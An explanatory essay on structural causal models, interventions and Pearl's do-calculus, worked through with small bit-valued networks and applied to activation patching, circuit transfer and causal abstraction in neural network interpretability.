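# Structural causal models and the do-calculus as tools for testing hypotheses about mechanisms inside neural networks

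## What are a structural causal model and an intervention?

A structural causal model is a list of variables, each with a function that computes its value from other variables or from inputs outside the model. In *The Foundations of Causal Inference* (2010), the computer scientist Judea Pearl describes these models as a generalisation of the systems of equations that economists and social scientists used in the 1950s and 1960s. Pearl and others developed them into a mathematical theory of cause and effect that researchers now use in medicine, economics and several other sciences.

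In most of those sciences, researchers can't directly observe the equations that govern the patient or the economy, whereas a trained neural network's equations are all stored in a file. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, still use Pearl's formalism because it gives an exact meaning to claims such as "this component causes the answer". It also gives them a way to test such a claim, which is to overwrite the component's value, leave everything else alone, and observe the network's output.

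### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is one large function made of many small ones. The first layer takes an input, such as an image or a text converted into numbers, and passes its results to the second layer, and so on to the output. Each layer is made of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. More generally, an activation is any number, or vector of numbers, that a network computes internally while processing an input.

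Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. An image classifier outputs a score for each category, and a language model outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Most language models also contain attention heads, which bring information from the activations at other positions in the text into the computation at the current position. Like a neuron, an attention head can be treated here as a function that computes later activations from earlier ones.

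### The definition

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give the standard definition. A structural causal model has four parts:

- a set U of outside variables (also called exogenous), whose values come from beyond the model;
- a set V of inside variables (endogenous), whose values the model computes;
- one function for each inside variable, which takes some of the other variables as arguments and returns a value;
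- a probability distribution P(U) over the outside variables.

A variable's parents are the inside variables that the function computing it takes as arguments. The model's graph has an arrow from each parent to each of its children. If no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself, the graph is acyclic, and the outside values determine every other value in the model.

The equals sign in these equations has a direction. "Y = H" means that Y gets its value from H, so changing H changes Y, but overwriting Y does not change H. Without this asymmetry, which ordinary algebra lacks, the equations could not express causes.

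A feedforward network, in which information only moves from earlier layers to later ones, fits the definition directly. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses a network with two hidden layers as a running example. In slightly different letters it reads

L1 = f1(X), L2 = f2(L1), Y = f3(L2).

Here X is the only outside variable, L1 and L2 are the activations of the two layers, and Y is the output. The weights, the constants and the simple function applied at each neuron determine f1, f2 and f3. Nothing inside the network is random, so the input determines all the activations and the output.

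All the randomness in the model comes from the choice of input, so that choice is part of the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines a network's causal model as the network paired with a distribution over inputs. The distribution represents the behaviour under study, such as answering arithmetic questions. Switching to geography questions gives a different causal model, and any result averaged over inputs may change even though the network's functions are the same.

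The analyst also chooses how much of the network each variable represents, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. Each choice gives a correct causal model of the network as long as the functions are composed accordingly.

### An example with one bit

The following network is small enough to check by hand. Let X be a fair bit, that is, 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. Two neurons copy it and the output copies the first neuron:

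H1 = X, H2 = X, Y = H1.

The output neuron's weights are 1 on H1 and 0 on H2. A diagram of the architecture would show a wire from H2 to the output, but the causal graph has no arrow there. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, derive the arrows from the functions. One variable is a parent of another only if, for some setting of all the remaining variables, changing the first changes the second. Changing H2 never changes Y, whatever the setting of the other variables, so H2 is not a parent of Y.

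When this network runs undisturbed, its four variables are either all 0 or all 1. In recorded runs, H2 therefore predicts the output perfectly, and P(Y=1 | H2=1) = 1.

### Hard and soft interventions

An intervention replaces one or more of the functions and leaves the others as they were. A hard intervention, written do(H = h), replaces the function that computes H with the constant h. Under do(H2=1) the example becomes

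H1 = X, H2 = 1, Y = H1.

The input X is still a fair bit, H1 still copies it and Y still copies H1, so P(Y=1 | do(H2=1)) = 1/2. P(Y=1 | H2=1) was 1 because conditioning keeps only the runs in which H2 happened to be 1. Those are the runs with X=1, and their output is always 1. The intervention keeps every run and sets H2 to 1 in all of them, including the half with X=0, where the output stays 0. H2 therefore predicts the output without affecting it. Intervening on the other neuron gives P(Y=1 | do(H1=1)) = 1, because Y copies H1.

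Bareinboim and colleagues make the same point with two dice. An observer sees only their sum and their difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference must be 0. If the observer reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the probability that the difference is 0 is still 1/6.

A soft intervention replaces a function with another function, which may still depend on the variable's parents. For example, replacing H1 = X with H1 = 1 − X makes the output the opposite of the input on every run, although the output still equals 1 on half of the runs. In Asiaee's network, setting a neuron to zero is a hard intervention, and replacing the computation of a group of neurons with a linear map plus a constant is a soft one. Steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to an activation to push a model's behaviour in some direction, is also soft, because the new function is the old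 one plus the vector.

### Three kinds of question

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl sorts questions about a system into three layers: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Association concerns what we can learn by watching, for example that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention concerns what would happen if we took an action, such as doubling the price of the toothpaste. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different. Pearl puts counterfactuals on top because a model we can use to answer counterfactual questions also lets us answer the other two kinds.

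For the bit network the three questions might be these.

- Association: among runs with H2=1, how often is the output 1? Always.
- Intervention: if H2 is set to 1 in all runs, how often is the output 1? Half of the time.
- Counterfactual: on this run the input was 1 and the output was 1. What would the output have been had H2 been 0? Still 1. And had H1 been 0? Then 0.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the scheme to a language model that refuses harmful requests. A probe, a classifier trained to read a property from activations without intervening on them, may predict from some layer whether the model will refuse. This association shows that refusal can be decoded from the layer. Overwriting the layer's activations and counting refusals answers an interventional question. The counterfactual question is which change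 to the activations would have made the model refuse a specific harmful prompt that it had complied with.

### Why one kind of answer does not settle the next

Suppose an experimenter has unlimited recordings of the bit network but no access to its weights. The recordings fit Y = H1, Y = H2 and Y = H1 OR H2 equally well, because these wirings produce different outputs only when someone intervenes. In the OR wiring, the output is 1 if at least one neuron is 1. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through this wiring as an example of two pathways that are each sufficient for the output.

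| Output function | P(Y=1 \| H2=1) | P(Y=1 \| do(H2=1)) | P(Y=1 \| do(H2=0)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = H1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Y = H2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y = H1 OR H2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

If we set H2 to 0, the output is 1 half of the time, both in a network whose output doesn't depend on H2 and in one where H2 serves as a backup for H1. An experimenter who only sets H2 to 0 therefore can't tell the two networks apart. Setting H2 to 1 distinguishes them. So does setting H1 to 0, which makes the output always 0 in the first network, while in the second it is still 1 half of the time.

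An association can have the opposite direction from the causal effect. In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74 per cent of patients who took a drug survived, against 32 per cent of those who did not. Yet 25 per cent would survive if everyone were given the drug, and 40 per cent if no one were. Doctors in the example prescribe the drug mostly to patients with a certain symptom, and only people with a natural resistance to the disease ever show that symptom. Resistance therefore makes both treatment and survival more likely. The input to a neural network is a similar common cause. It affects nearly every activation at once, so many activations will correlate with an output to which they contribute nothing. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Elazar and others that how well a probe reads a property is not correlated with how much the property matters to the model's task.

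The step from interventions to counterfactuals can also fail, and the failure is harder to see. Bareinboim and colleagues compare two possible worlds in which a coin decides who gets a treatment X and a second coin, U, affects recovery Y. In the first world, Y = U for everyone, so the treatment does nothing. In the second, Y = U for treated patients and Y = 1 − U for untreated ones. A randomised trial gives the same result in both worlds, with half of the treated and half of the untreated patients recovering. If a treated patient died (X = 1, Y = 0), U must have been 0 in both worlds. Without the treatment, that patient would still have died in the first world but would have lived in the second. No amount of trial data can distinguish the two worlds, because the trial only measures group averages, not what would have happened to a particular patient under the other treatment.

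Something similar can happen in a network when researchers report only averages. Suppose the two copies H1 = X and H2 = X instead feed an output that is 1 when they agree and 0 when they differ. The output then equals H1 under do(H2=1) and 1 − H1 under do(H2=0). Its average is 1/2 in both cases, as in the network that ignores H2. A table of average effects would therefore show no effect for H2, even though changing H2 flips the output on every input.

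Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such gaps are normal. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem applies to all structural causal models with a given finite set of observed variables. If one draws a model at random from any smooth distribution over these models, the probability that facts of a lower layer determine all facts of a higher layer is zero. The gap between association and intervention exists for every model, because there is always another model with the same associations but different intervention effects. Researchers who want to infer these effects from associations without doing the experiment must add assumptions, usually in the form of a graph. Pearl's do-calculus is a set of rules for deriving what follows from those assumptions.

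Claims in interpretability papers are often worded more strongly than their kind of evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with what each method could establish. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported. They sorted the claims by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", some of which may just be habits of the field, so the count measures loose phrasing more than false findings.

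### What is unusual about networks

The theorem has exceptions, and neural networks come close to being one. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) gives the simplest case, a fully deterministic model, in which the answers about interventions determine the answers about counterfactuals. The patient puzzle arises because nobody observed U and nobody can treat the same patient twice under the same U. In a network, U is the input, which the experimenter chose and can feed in again. If the experimenter keeps the input fixed, overwrites one activation and recomputes everything downstream, the result is exactly what the output would have been for that input had the activation been different, so the counterfactual doesn't have to be estimated.

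Activation patching, the usual experiment, copies activations from one run into another and measures the change in output. Joshi and colleagues classify its results as interventional rather than counterfactual. Pearl's procedure for computing a counterfactual has three steps: abduction uses what happened to infer the outside factors behind it, action makes the change, and prediction computes the result with the inferred factors held fixed. In Joshi and colleagues' example, a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have produced if layer 5 had held the activations that belong to "The Colosseum is in". They argue that patching performs the action but lacks the structural model that abduction and prediction need.

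This objection seems too strong for questions about activations. The outside factor is the known prompt, so abduction has nothing left to infer, and the network itself is the structural model that prediction needs. The objection has more force in two other situations. First, many patching studies report an average over prompts, which can hide effects on individual prompts, as with the neuron that flips every output while its average effect stays at zero. Second, some claims concern a concept, such as what the model would have answered had it represented the tower as standing in Rome. The function that computes that variable isn't given, so researchers have to propose which activations make it up, and they can be wrong. Joshi and colleagues themselves list the question of when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in language models as open.

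Sampling adds a complication. A language model first computes a probability for every possible next token, and a separate step then draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls the draw, and at temperature 0 the model simply takes the most probable token. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, discusses what a counterfactual means in each case. His subject is changed prompts, but the reasoning carries over to changed activations. At temperature 0 the model is a function, at least approximately, and everyone agrees that running it again gives the counterfactual. With sampling switched on, the answer depends on how one represents the draw:

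- The draw really comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic program, so one can hold its state fixed and rerun.
- One can use the Gumbel method, which adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the largest total, and hold those random numbers fixed.
- One can treat the draw as truly random, in which case the original output carries no information about the counterfactual one and a fresh draw is the right answer.

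Holding the Gumbel numbers fixed can give a different counterfactual probability from drawing new ones. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4, and that it happened to answer "yes". An edit raises the probability of "yes" to 0.7. With the Gumbel numbers held fixed, the answer would certainly still have been "yes", because the edit only made "yes" more likely. With a fresh draw, it would have been "yes" with probability 0.7. Beckers regards the fresh draw as the general meaning of the counterfactual and the Gumbel version as a deliberate bias towards outputs close to the original, which suits only some purposes. Experiments on mechanisms can usually avoid the choice by taking the probabilities as the output, since the network computes them before any draw.

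Researchers can measure and set every activation in a neural network with perfect precision, and can compute exact counterfactuals on demand. Geiger and colleagues observe that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, down to each weight, but that people still don't understand from these facts how it works. They contrast networks with brains, economies and the weather, where the microscopic facts are out of reach.

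Part of the difficulty is the number of possible interventions. In a network whose activations are all bits, a hard intervention can leave each activation alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1. The two hidden neurons in the example therefore allow 9 combinations, including the one that changes nothing. A hundred such neurons allow about 5 × 10^47. Real networks have far more neurons, and their activations can take more than two values.

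*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that intervening on a single neuron reveals a causal link to all the neurons downstream of it, which only reproduces the architecture. In the bit network, the output does not depend on H2 because one weight is exactly 0. Trained networks seldom have weights of exactly 0, so nearly every neuron has some effect on the output, and testing for any effect at all rarely distinguishes one neuron from another. It is more useful to test how much a component matters, on which inputs, and in what role. Describing the role requires concepts that the weights do not supply, so researchers usually write a second, much smaller causal model whose variables people can interpret.

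## When does a network that can be fully inspected need the do-calculus?

Anyone who has a network's weights can find out what an intervention does by carrying it out. Pearl devised the do-calculus for researchers who can't carry out the intervention they want to study. Pearl's *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995) opens with the example of fumigants that kill eelworms in oat fields. Farmers insist on choosing which plots to fumigate, and their choice depends on last year's eelworm population, which nobody measured. The treated plots therefore differ from the untreated ones before treatment, so comparing their yields is misleading however many plots there are.

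The do-calculus consists of three rules for rewriting an expression such as P(y | do(x)). If the final expression contains no do, we can compute the effect from existing records without an experiment. Each rule has a condition that the causal graph must meet, and all three conditions use a test called d-separation.

### Reading independence off a graph

A path between two variables is any chain of arrows that joins them, whichever way the arrows point. Whether the path carries information between them depends on how the arrows meet at the variables in between, and on which of those variables we have observed.

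If the arrows run A → B → C or A ← B → C, then A and C are usually correlated, and the correlation disappears once we know B. In the copied-bit network (H1 = X, H2 = X, Y = H1), H2 and Y are correlated only because both depend on X. Among runs with the same X, H2 gives no information about Y.

If the arrows meet head to head, A → B ← C, observing B or anything downstream of it connects A and C instead of separating them. B is then called a collider on that path. For example, two fair coin flips are independent, but if a lamp lights only when they match, then seeing the lamp on and the first coin show heads tells us that the second shows heads too.

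A set of variables W blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider in W, or a collider that is outside W and has no descendants in W. W d-separates A from C if it blocks every path between them. A and C are then independent given W in every probability distribution that a model with this graph can produce.

### The three rules

Let Y be the outcome, A a set of variables already intervened on, B the set under consideration, and W a set of observed variables. A and W may be empty.

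- Rule 1, adding or dropping an observation: P(y | do(a), b, w) = P(y | do(a), w) if A and W together d-separate B from Y in the graph without the arrows into A. Once someone has set A, its usual causes no longer affect it, so those arrows go. In the graph that remains, the ordinary test decides whether seeing B is informative about Y.
- Rule 2, exchanging an action for an observation: P(y | do(a), do(b), w) = P(y | do(a), b, w) if A and W d-separate B from Y in the graph without the arrows into A and without the arrows out of B. Any remaining connection between B and Y runs through B's causes. If A and W block all such connections, seeing b is as good as setting it.
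- Rule 3, adding or dropping an action: P(y | do(a), do(b), w) = P(y | do(a), w) if A and W d-separate B from Y in the graph without the arrows into A and without the arrows into B. There is one exception: arrows into a member of B stay if that member is still an ancestor of something in W after the arrows into A have gone. In plain terms, setting B makes no difference to Y if it has no open route to Y.

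The exception in Rule 3 matters if the copied-bit network has one more neuron, W, which copies H2. In the recorded runs with W = 0, the input was always 0, so P(Y=1 | W=0) = 0. Under do(H2=0), W is 0 on every run and carries no information about the input, so P(Y=1 | do(H2=0), W=0) = 1/2. Although H2 has no effect on Y, we can't drop do(H2=0), because it changes what we can infer from W. The exception keeps the arrow from X to H2, so the path H2 ← X → H1 → Y stays open and Rule 3 does not apply.

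The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The do-calculus* gives an equivalent version in which every variable has a switch. When the switch is off, the variable follows its usual function. Otherwise, it takes the value the switch is set to. Rule 3 then needs no exception, and we may drop the action on B if A and W d-separate B's switch from Y in the graph without the arrows into A.

Rule 1 of the do-calculus is redundant. Huang and Valtorta (2006), in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, derive it by using Rule 2 to turn the observation into an action and Rule 3 to delete the action. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) points out that any result of the calculus also follows from ordinary probability theory together with the definition of an intervention. The rules save work but add no knowledge beyond what is in the graph and the records.

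In the copied-bit network, the arrows are X → H1, X → H2 and H1 → Y. To find P(Y=1 | do(H2=1)), we remove the arrow into H2. That leaves H2 with no connections, so Rule 3 gives P(Y=1 | do(H2=1)) = P(Y=1), which is 1/2, as in the edited network. This derivation relies on there being no arrow from H2 to Y, which we know only because that weight is 0. A graph drawn from the architecture alone would include the arrow, so Rule 3 would not apply.

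### Back-door and front-door adjustment

Researchers seldom apply the rules of the do-calculus directly, because a few formulas derived from them cover the common cases. The best known is back-door adjustment, which computes the effect of H on Y using a set of recorded variables Z. Pearl's back-door criterion requires that no member of Z is a descendant of H, and that Z blocks every path between H and Y that has an arrow into H. If Z meets this criterion, the adjustment formula follows from the rules in three steps.

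1. Split the effect by the value of Z: P(y | do(h)) = Σz P(y | do(h), z) P(z | do(h)).
2. Apply Rule 3 to the last term. Setting H can't change variables that are not downstream of it, so P(z | do(h)) = P(z).
3. Apply Rule 2 to the other term. Z blocks every back-door path, so P(y | do(h), z) = P(y | h, z).

Adjusting for Z gives P(y | do(h)) = Σz P(y | h, z) P(z). This weights each term by the probability of z in the whole population, whereas ordinary conditioning would weight it by P(z | h).

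Suppose the second neuron in the copied-bit network, H2, equals the input X on 90 per cent of runs and its opposite on the other 10 per cent. The output Y still equals X. In the recordings P(Y=1 | H2=1) = 0.9, which looks like a strong effect. Adjusting for X gives P(Y=1 | H2=1, X=0) × 1/2 + P(Y=1 | H2=1, X=1) × 1/2 = 0 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2 = 1/2, the correct answer. The conditional probability in the first term is computed from the 5 per cent of runs in which the input was 0 and H2 was 1.

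The front-door formula covers some cases in which nobody has measured the common cause. In Pearl's example, smoking leads to tar deposits in the lungs, which lead to cancer, and an unobserved gene may cause both cancer and a craving for nicotine. The formula requires that every causal path from smoking to cancer goes through tar, that no open back-door path connects smoking and tar, and that conditioning on smoking blocks every back-door path between tar and cancer.

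The first link is easy. The path from smoking through the gene to tar contains a collider at cancer, so Rule 2 gives P(t | do(s)) = P(t | s). For the second link, adjusting for smoking gives P(c | do(t)) = Σs′ P(c | t, s′) P(s′), where s′ runs over all levels of smoking. To join the two, Rule 2 turns the observed tar level into one that we set, and Rule 3 then drops the action on smoking, which has no other route to cancer. The result is

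P(c | do(s)) = Σt P(t | s) Σs′ P(c | t, s′) P(s′).

Every term on the right is available from records of smoking, tar and cancer, but the assumption that smoking causes cancer only through tar has to come from outside those records.

### Are three rules enough?

In 1995 Pearl did not know whether the rules could derive every identifiable effect, meaning every effect that the graph and the recorded probabilities determine uniquely. In 2006 two teams independently proved that the rules can. Huang and Valtorta took an algorithm they had already shown to succeed on every identifiable effect and derived each of its steps from the rules. Shpitser and Pearl (2006), in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, extended a separate proof of their own to effects within an observed subgroup, such as P(y | do(x), z).

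Because the do-calculus is complete, if no sequence of steps removes the do, then two models exist with the same graph and the same data but different effects. No method can then determine the effect from the graph and data alone. Every such graph contains a pattern that Shpitser and Pearl call a hedge. In the simplest case, a hidden variable affects both a treatment and an outcome directly downstream of it, so any part of the correlation between treatment and outcome might be due to the hidden variable.

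Some related questions remain difficult even though the do-calculus is complete. *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) considers a researcher who already has a formula and wants to know whether it is correct. Deriving a different formula does not show whether the original one is correct.

### An experiment that costs one forward pass

Much of this theory deals with hidden variables, and a network that can be fully inspected has none. Shpitser and Pearl note that all effects are identifiable when there are no hidden common causes. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, writes that anyone with a fully specified model can easily compute the distribution that results from an intervention. A network file and a set of inputs together form such a model.

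In the refusal example, a probe's accuracy does not establish the layer's effect because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, an earlier layer might encode another concept that influences both the activations and the refusal. An epidemiologist would look for variables to adjust for, but an interpretability researcher can overwrite the layer instead, which takes one edited forward pass per prompt. Adjustment would require estimating conditional probabilities over thousands of real-valued activations, and would only approximate the effect that the edited runs give exactly for those prompts.

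A graph still makes some runs unnecessary, since it shows, for example, that editing a late layer can't change an earlier one. But trained networks have few missing arrows between one layer and the next, so Rule 3 rarely rules out an effect that researchers would want to test.

### When recordings cannot give the answer

It can also be impossible to work out the effect of an intervention from recordings of a deterministic network. Let H1 = X and H2 = X as before, and let Y = H1 XOR H2, which is 1 when the two neurons differ and 0 when they agree. They always agree in undisturbed runs, so Y is always 0. If we set H2 to 1, Y becomes 1 whenever X is 0, so P(Y=1 | do(H2=1)) = 1/2.

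H1 meets the back-door criterion here, but adjusting for it requires P(Y=1 | H2=1, H1=0), and no recorded run has H2=1 and H1=0. A different output function, "H1 AND NOT H2", shows how much this matters. It has the same causal graph and is 1 only if H1 is 1 and H2 is 0.

| H1 | H2 | Share of undisturbed runs | Output of H1 XOR H2 | Output of H1 AND NOT H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
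| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | none | 1 | 1 |

Both networks output 0 in every recording. Under do(H2=1), the first outputs 1 half of the time and the second never does. No amount of recorded data can distinguish them, even though the graph is known and every variable is observed.

The theorems about identifiability avoid this case by assuming positivity, which means that the relevant combinations of values have a probability above zero. The strict version requires this of every combination of the observed variables. Shpitser and Pearl use a weaker version, in which each value that we set must have positive probability given the variable's observed parents. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues, 2022) shows that methods based on the do-calculus give wrong results without such an assumption. In its example, a hidden coin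 gives two variables the same value, much as X does here. Standard algorithms classify the effect of setting the two variables to different values as identifiable, but two models with identical records give different values for that effect.

Inside a network, even the weaker condition fails at every activation, because an activation's parents fix its value and an intervention is only interesting if it sets a different one. Adjusting for less than all the parents sometimes helps. Suppose the input consists of two independent fair bits, X1 and X2, with H1 = X1, H2 = X1 OR X2 and Y = H1 XOR H2. H2=1 occurs both with H1=0 and with H1=1, so adjusting for H1 correctly gives P(Y=1 | do(H2=1)) = 1/2. But H2=0 never occurs with H1=1, so recordings still can't determine the effect of do(H2=0). How much a researcher can learn from recordings therefore depends on the variety of the inputs as well as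 the wiring.

*Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026) lists several positivity conditions from the literature that are sufficient for identification, and describes the search for necessary ones as open. Real-valued activations add a difficulty because any exact value usually has probability zero. *Notes on Forré's Notion of Conditional Independence and Causal Calculus* (2026) explains that an identification result that holds for almost all values of continuous variables may still fail at individual values.

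Determinism also makes it harder to infer the graph from data. D-separation still implies independence, but a deterministic network has additional independences that its graph does not show. In the copied-bit network, an arrow joins H1 to Y, but the two are independent given H2, because the value of H2 determines the input and therefore both H1 and Y. A program that reconstructs causal graphs from independences in recorded activations could therefore report that H1 does not affect the output, although it is the only neuron that does.

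Extra independences are sometimes useful. Chen and Darwiche (2024), in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, study variables known to be deterministic functions of their parents when the functions themselves are unknown. Knowing this can make an otherwise unidentifiable effect identifiable and some measurements unnecessary. They also warn that determinism may contradict the positivity assumptions of the standard methods, so an analyst has to state both assumptions and check that they are compatible. Someone who has the network's weights already knows the functions and does not need these results.

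### Concepts that occur together in text

The do-calculus becomes useful again when the variable of interest is outside the network. Suppose a classifier predicts star ratings from restaurant reviews, and we ask how much the quality of the food affects its prediction. We know of no activation that represents food quality, which affects the prediction through the words of the review. Restaurants with good food also tend to have good service, so simply comparing predictions for reviews of good and bad food mixes the effects of food and service.

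If service is the only confounder, back-door adjustment solves the problem by comparing reviews that agree about the service, then averaging over the levels of service. In 2022 Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues published CEBaB, a benchmark for such estimates. People rewrote short restaurant reviews to change one aspect, such as the food or the noise. Researchers can run a classifier on both versions to measure the concept's effect directly, then check estimates from other methods against that measurement. The rewriting is a real but imperfect experiment, because a person who changes the food in a review may also alter its tone.

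Positivity limits this approach too. If every review that praises the food also praises the service, no adjustment can separate the effects of the two. Joshi and colleagues describe the same limit for sparse shift autoencoders, a 2025 method that learns directions in activation space from pairs of texts that differ in several unlabelled concepts. The method provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, it cannot recover either one separately. Rewritten or generated texts can supply the missing combinations, which is often easier than finding a cleverer formula.

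### Models behind an interface

Many users can send prompts to a commercial model and read its replies but have no access to its activations. They don't need the do-calculus to measure the effect of a prompt, because choosing the prompt is an intervention. They may need it to estimate the effects of intermediate steps that they can see but not set.

Pearl's 1995 paper describes surrogate experiments, which estimate the effect of one variable by randomising another that is easier to control. To learn how cholesterol affects heart disease, for example, one might randomise people's diets. This works if diet affects the heart only through cholesterol and if the effect of cholesterol is identifiable once diet is randomised. The same approach can apply to a service in which one model summarises a document and a second model answers a question from the summary alone. An outsider who can vary the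 document and read the summary, but not edit it, can use the document as the surrogate. If nothing except the document influences both the summary and the answer, randomising documents is enough to estimate the summary's effect, at least for summaries that occur.

More often, researchers can intervene on some variables and only observe the others. *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (Kivva, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2023) proves that the do-calculus is still complete for certain mixtures of experimental and observational data, again assuming positivity. This result would suit an interface that let researchers edit a few internal values and kept the others fixed or hidden.

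Recent applications to language models mostly concern prompting. *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) uses front-door adjustment to try to remove the influence of biases inside the model, with the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its answer) in the role of tar. The paper extends the standard formula because other observed variables can interact with the chain of thought. *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the standard formula, on the grounds that the query is fixed and not a treatment that someone can switch on and off.

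The causal reading of such methods is questionable. The front-door criterion requires the question to affect the answer only through the written reasoning, but a language model normally still has the question in its context when it writes the answer. The hidden common cause is also hard to locate. It can't be the model's weights, because they are the same for every question and so can't make questions and answers vary together. The methods may still improve answers, but that isn't evidence that the graph is right.

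Very few published papers, if any, apply the three rules of the do-calculus to the activations of a trained network. *CGRL* (2026) applies Rules 2 and 3 to graph neural networks, but in a proof that supports a training method. Work on mechanisms usually takes only structural causal models and the definition of an intervention from Pearl. *The Tangled Web They Weave*, for example, treats a network as a structural causal model and tests for causal links by recomputing activations. Leaving out the rules is reasonable, because running a network with edited activations takes little compute.

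### Carrying a finding over to new inputs

Even with full access, an experimenter can't test inputs that don't exist yet, such as next year's user requests. Pearl calls the general problem of applying experimental results to a different population transportability. In his 2012 example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles measured a treatment's effect in each age group, and the goal is to work out the effect in New York, where people are older on average. He adds variables, written S, to the causal graph, with an arrow into every variable whose mechanism or distribution may differ between the cities. The effect is transportable if the rules of the do-calculus can rewrite it so that no term contains both S and a do, and the terms with S can be estimated from observations in New York.

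How to adjust the Los Angeles result for New York depends on how the cities differ. If they differ in age, the effect in New York is the average of the Los Angeles effects for each age group, weighted by New York's age distribution. Suppose instead that the cities have the same age distribution but differ in language proficiency, which correlates with age but affects neither the treatment nor the outcome. Then the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error.

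A network with fixed weights resembles the first case, because only the distribution of inputs can differ. Suppose overwriting an activation lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points on arithmetic prompts and by 5 on geography prompts. The average drop is then 33 points on a test set that is 80 per cent arithmetic and 20 per cent geography, but 8.5 points for users whose prompts are 10 per cent arithmetic and 90 per cent geography. This calculation assumes that the users' prompts of each kind resemble the tested ones in every way that influences the effect, and it can't be used for kinds of prompt that nobody tested.

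That assumption can easily fail. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) examines circuits, subsets of a network's components and connections said to produce a behaviour. The researchers varied a task, for instance by changing the syntax or an item's position, and searched for a circuit on each variant. In fewer than half of the pairs of variants, a circuit from one reproduced the model's behaviour on the other. For some pairs, neither circuit worked on the other variant, although this never happened among the arithmetic variants. Across 136 pairs, the median overlap between the circuits' most important connections was 0.45 where transfer failed in both directions and 0.54 where it succeeded in both, on a scale from 0 (no shared connections) to 1 (identical sets). The difference is small, so overlap alone would be a weak guide to whether a circuit transfers.

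These failures are consistent with the network's functions being fixed, since different inputs can make different parts of it matter. They also show that a task's name may be too coarse a category for reweighting. Joshi and colleagues ask whether transportability criteria could predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will generalise to. To apply the criteria, a researcher would first have to specify which features of a prompt change the effect. The network's own graph does not specify these features, because its variables are activations.

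## How is a hypothesis about a mechanism written as a causal model?

Researchers write a hypothesis about a mechanism as a causal model smaller than the network, called the high-level model, and a stated correspondence between its variables and parts of the network. Each variable has a meaning that people can state, such as "the first number is larger". The low-level model is the network itself, written as a structural causal model over its activations. The hypothesis is correct if interventions on the network have the same results as the matching interventions on the high-level model. This relation between the two models is called causal abstraction.

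### Why matching outputs is not enough

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a circuit with four input bits, A1 to A4. To write its algorithm as a causal model, we give each intermediate result a variable and each step a function:

- B1 = 1 if A1 = A2, otherwise 0
- B2 = 1 if A3 = A4, otherwise 0
- C = 1 if B1 = B2, otherwise 0

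Another algorithm counts the ones among the four bits and outputs 1 if the count is even. The two algorithms agree on all 16 inputs, so comparing their inputs and outputs can't distinguish them. They can respond differently, though, when an intermediate result is changed. Flipping B1 always flips the first algorithm's output. The second algorithm has no B1, and changing its count from 2 to 4 doesn't affect its output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that any program can be written as a causal model in this way.

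Cognitive scientists faced the same problem with minds. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites Zenon Pylyshyn's distinction between weak and strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function from inputs to outputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and the same functional architecture. The Turing test, for example, tests only for weak equivalence.

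Trained networks that behave alike can differ inside. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. All 30 had learned to report with 100 per cent accuracy whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. The researchers looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carried this information in each network. They tested a set by copying its activations from a run on another sequence, and accepted it if the network then answered as if it had read that other sequence in more than 90 per cent of cases. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. With a threshold of 95 per cent, five language models that had the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-2 small and differed only in their random seed needed either two or three attention heads for a task about names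 in a sentence.

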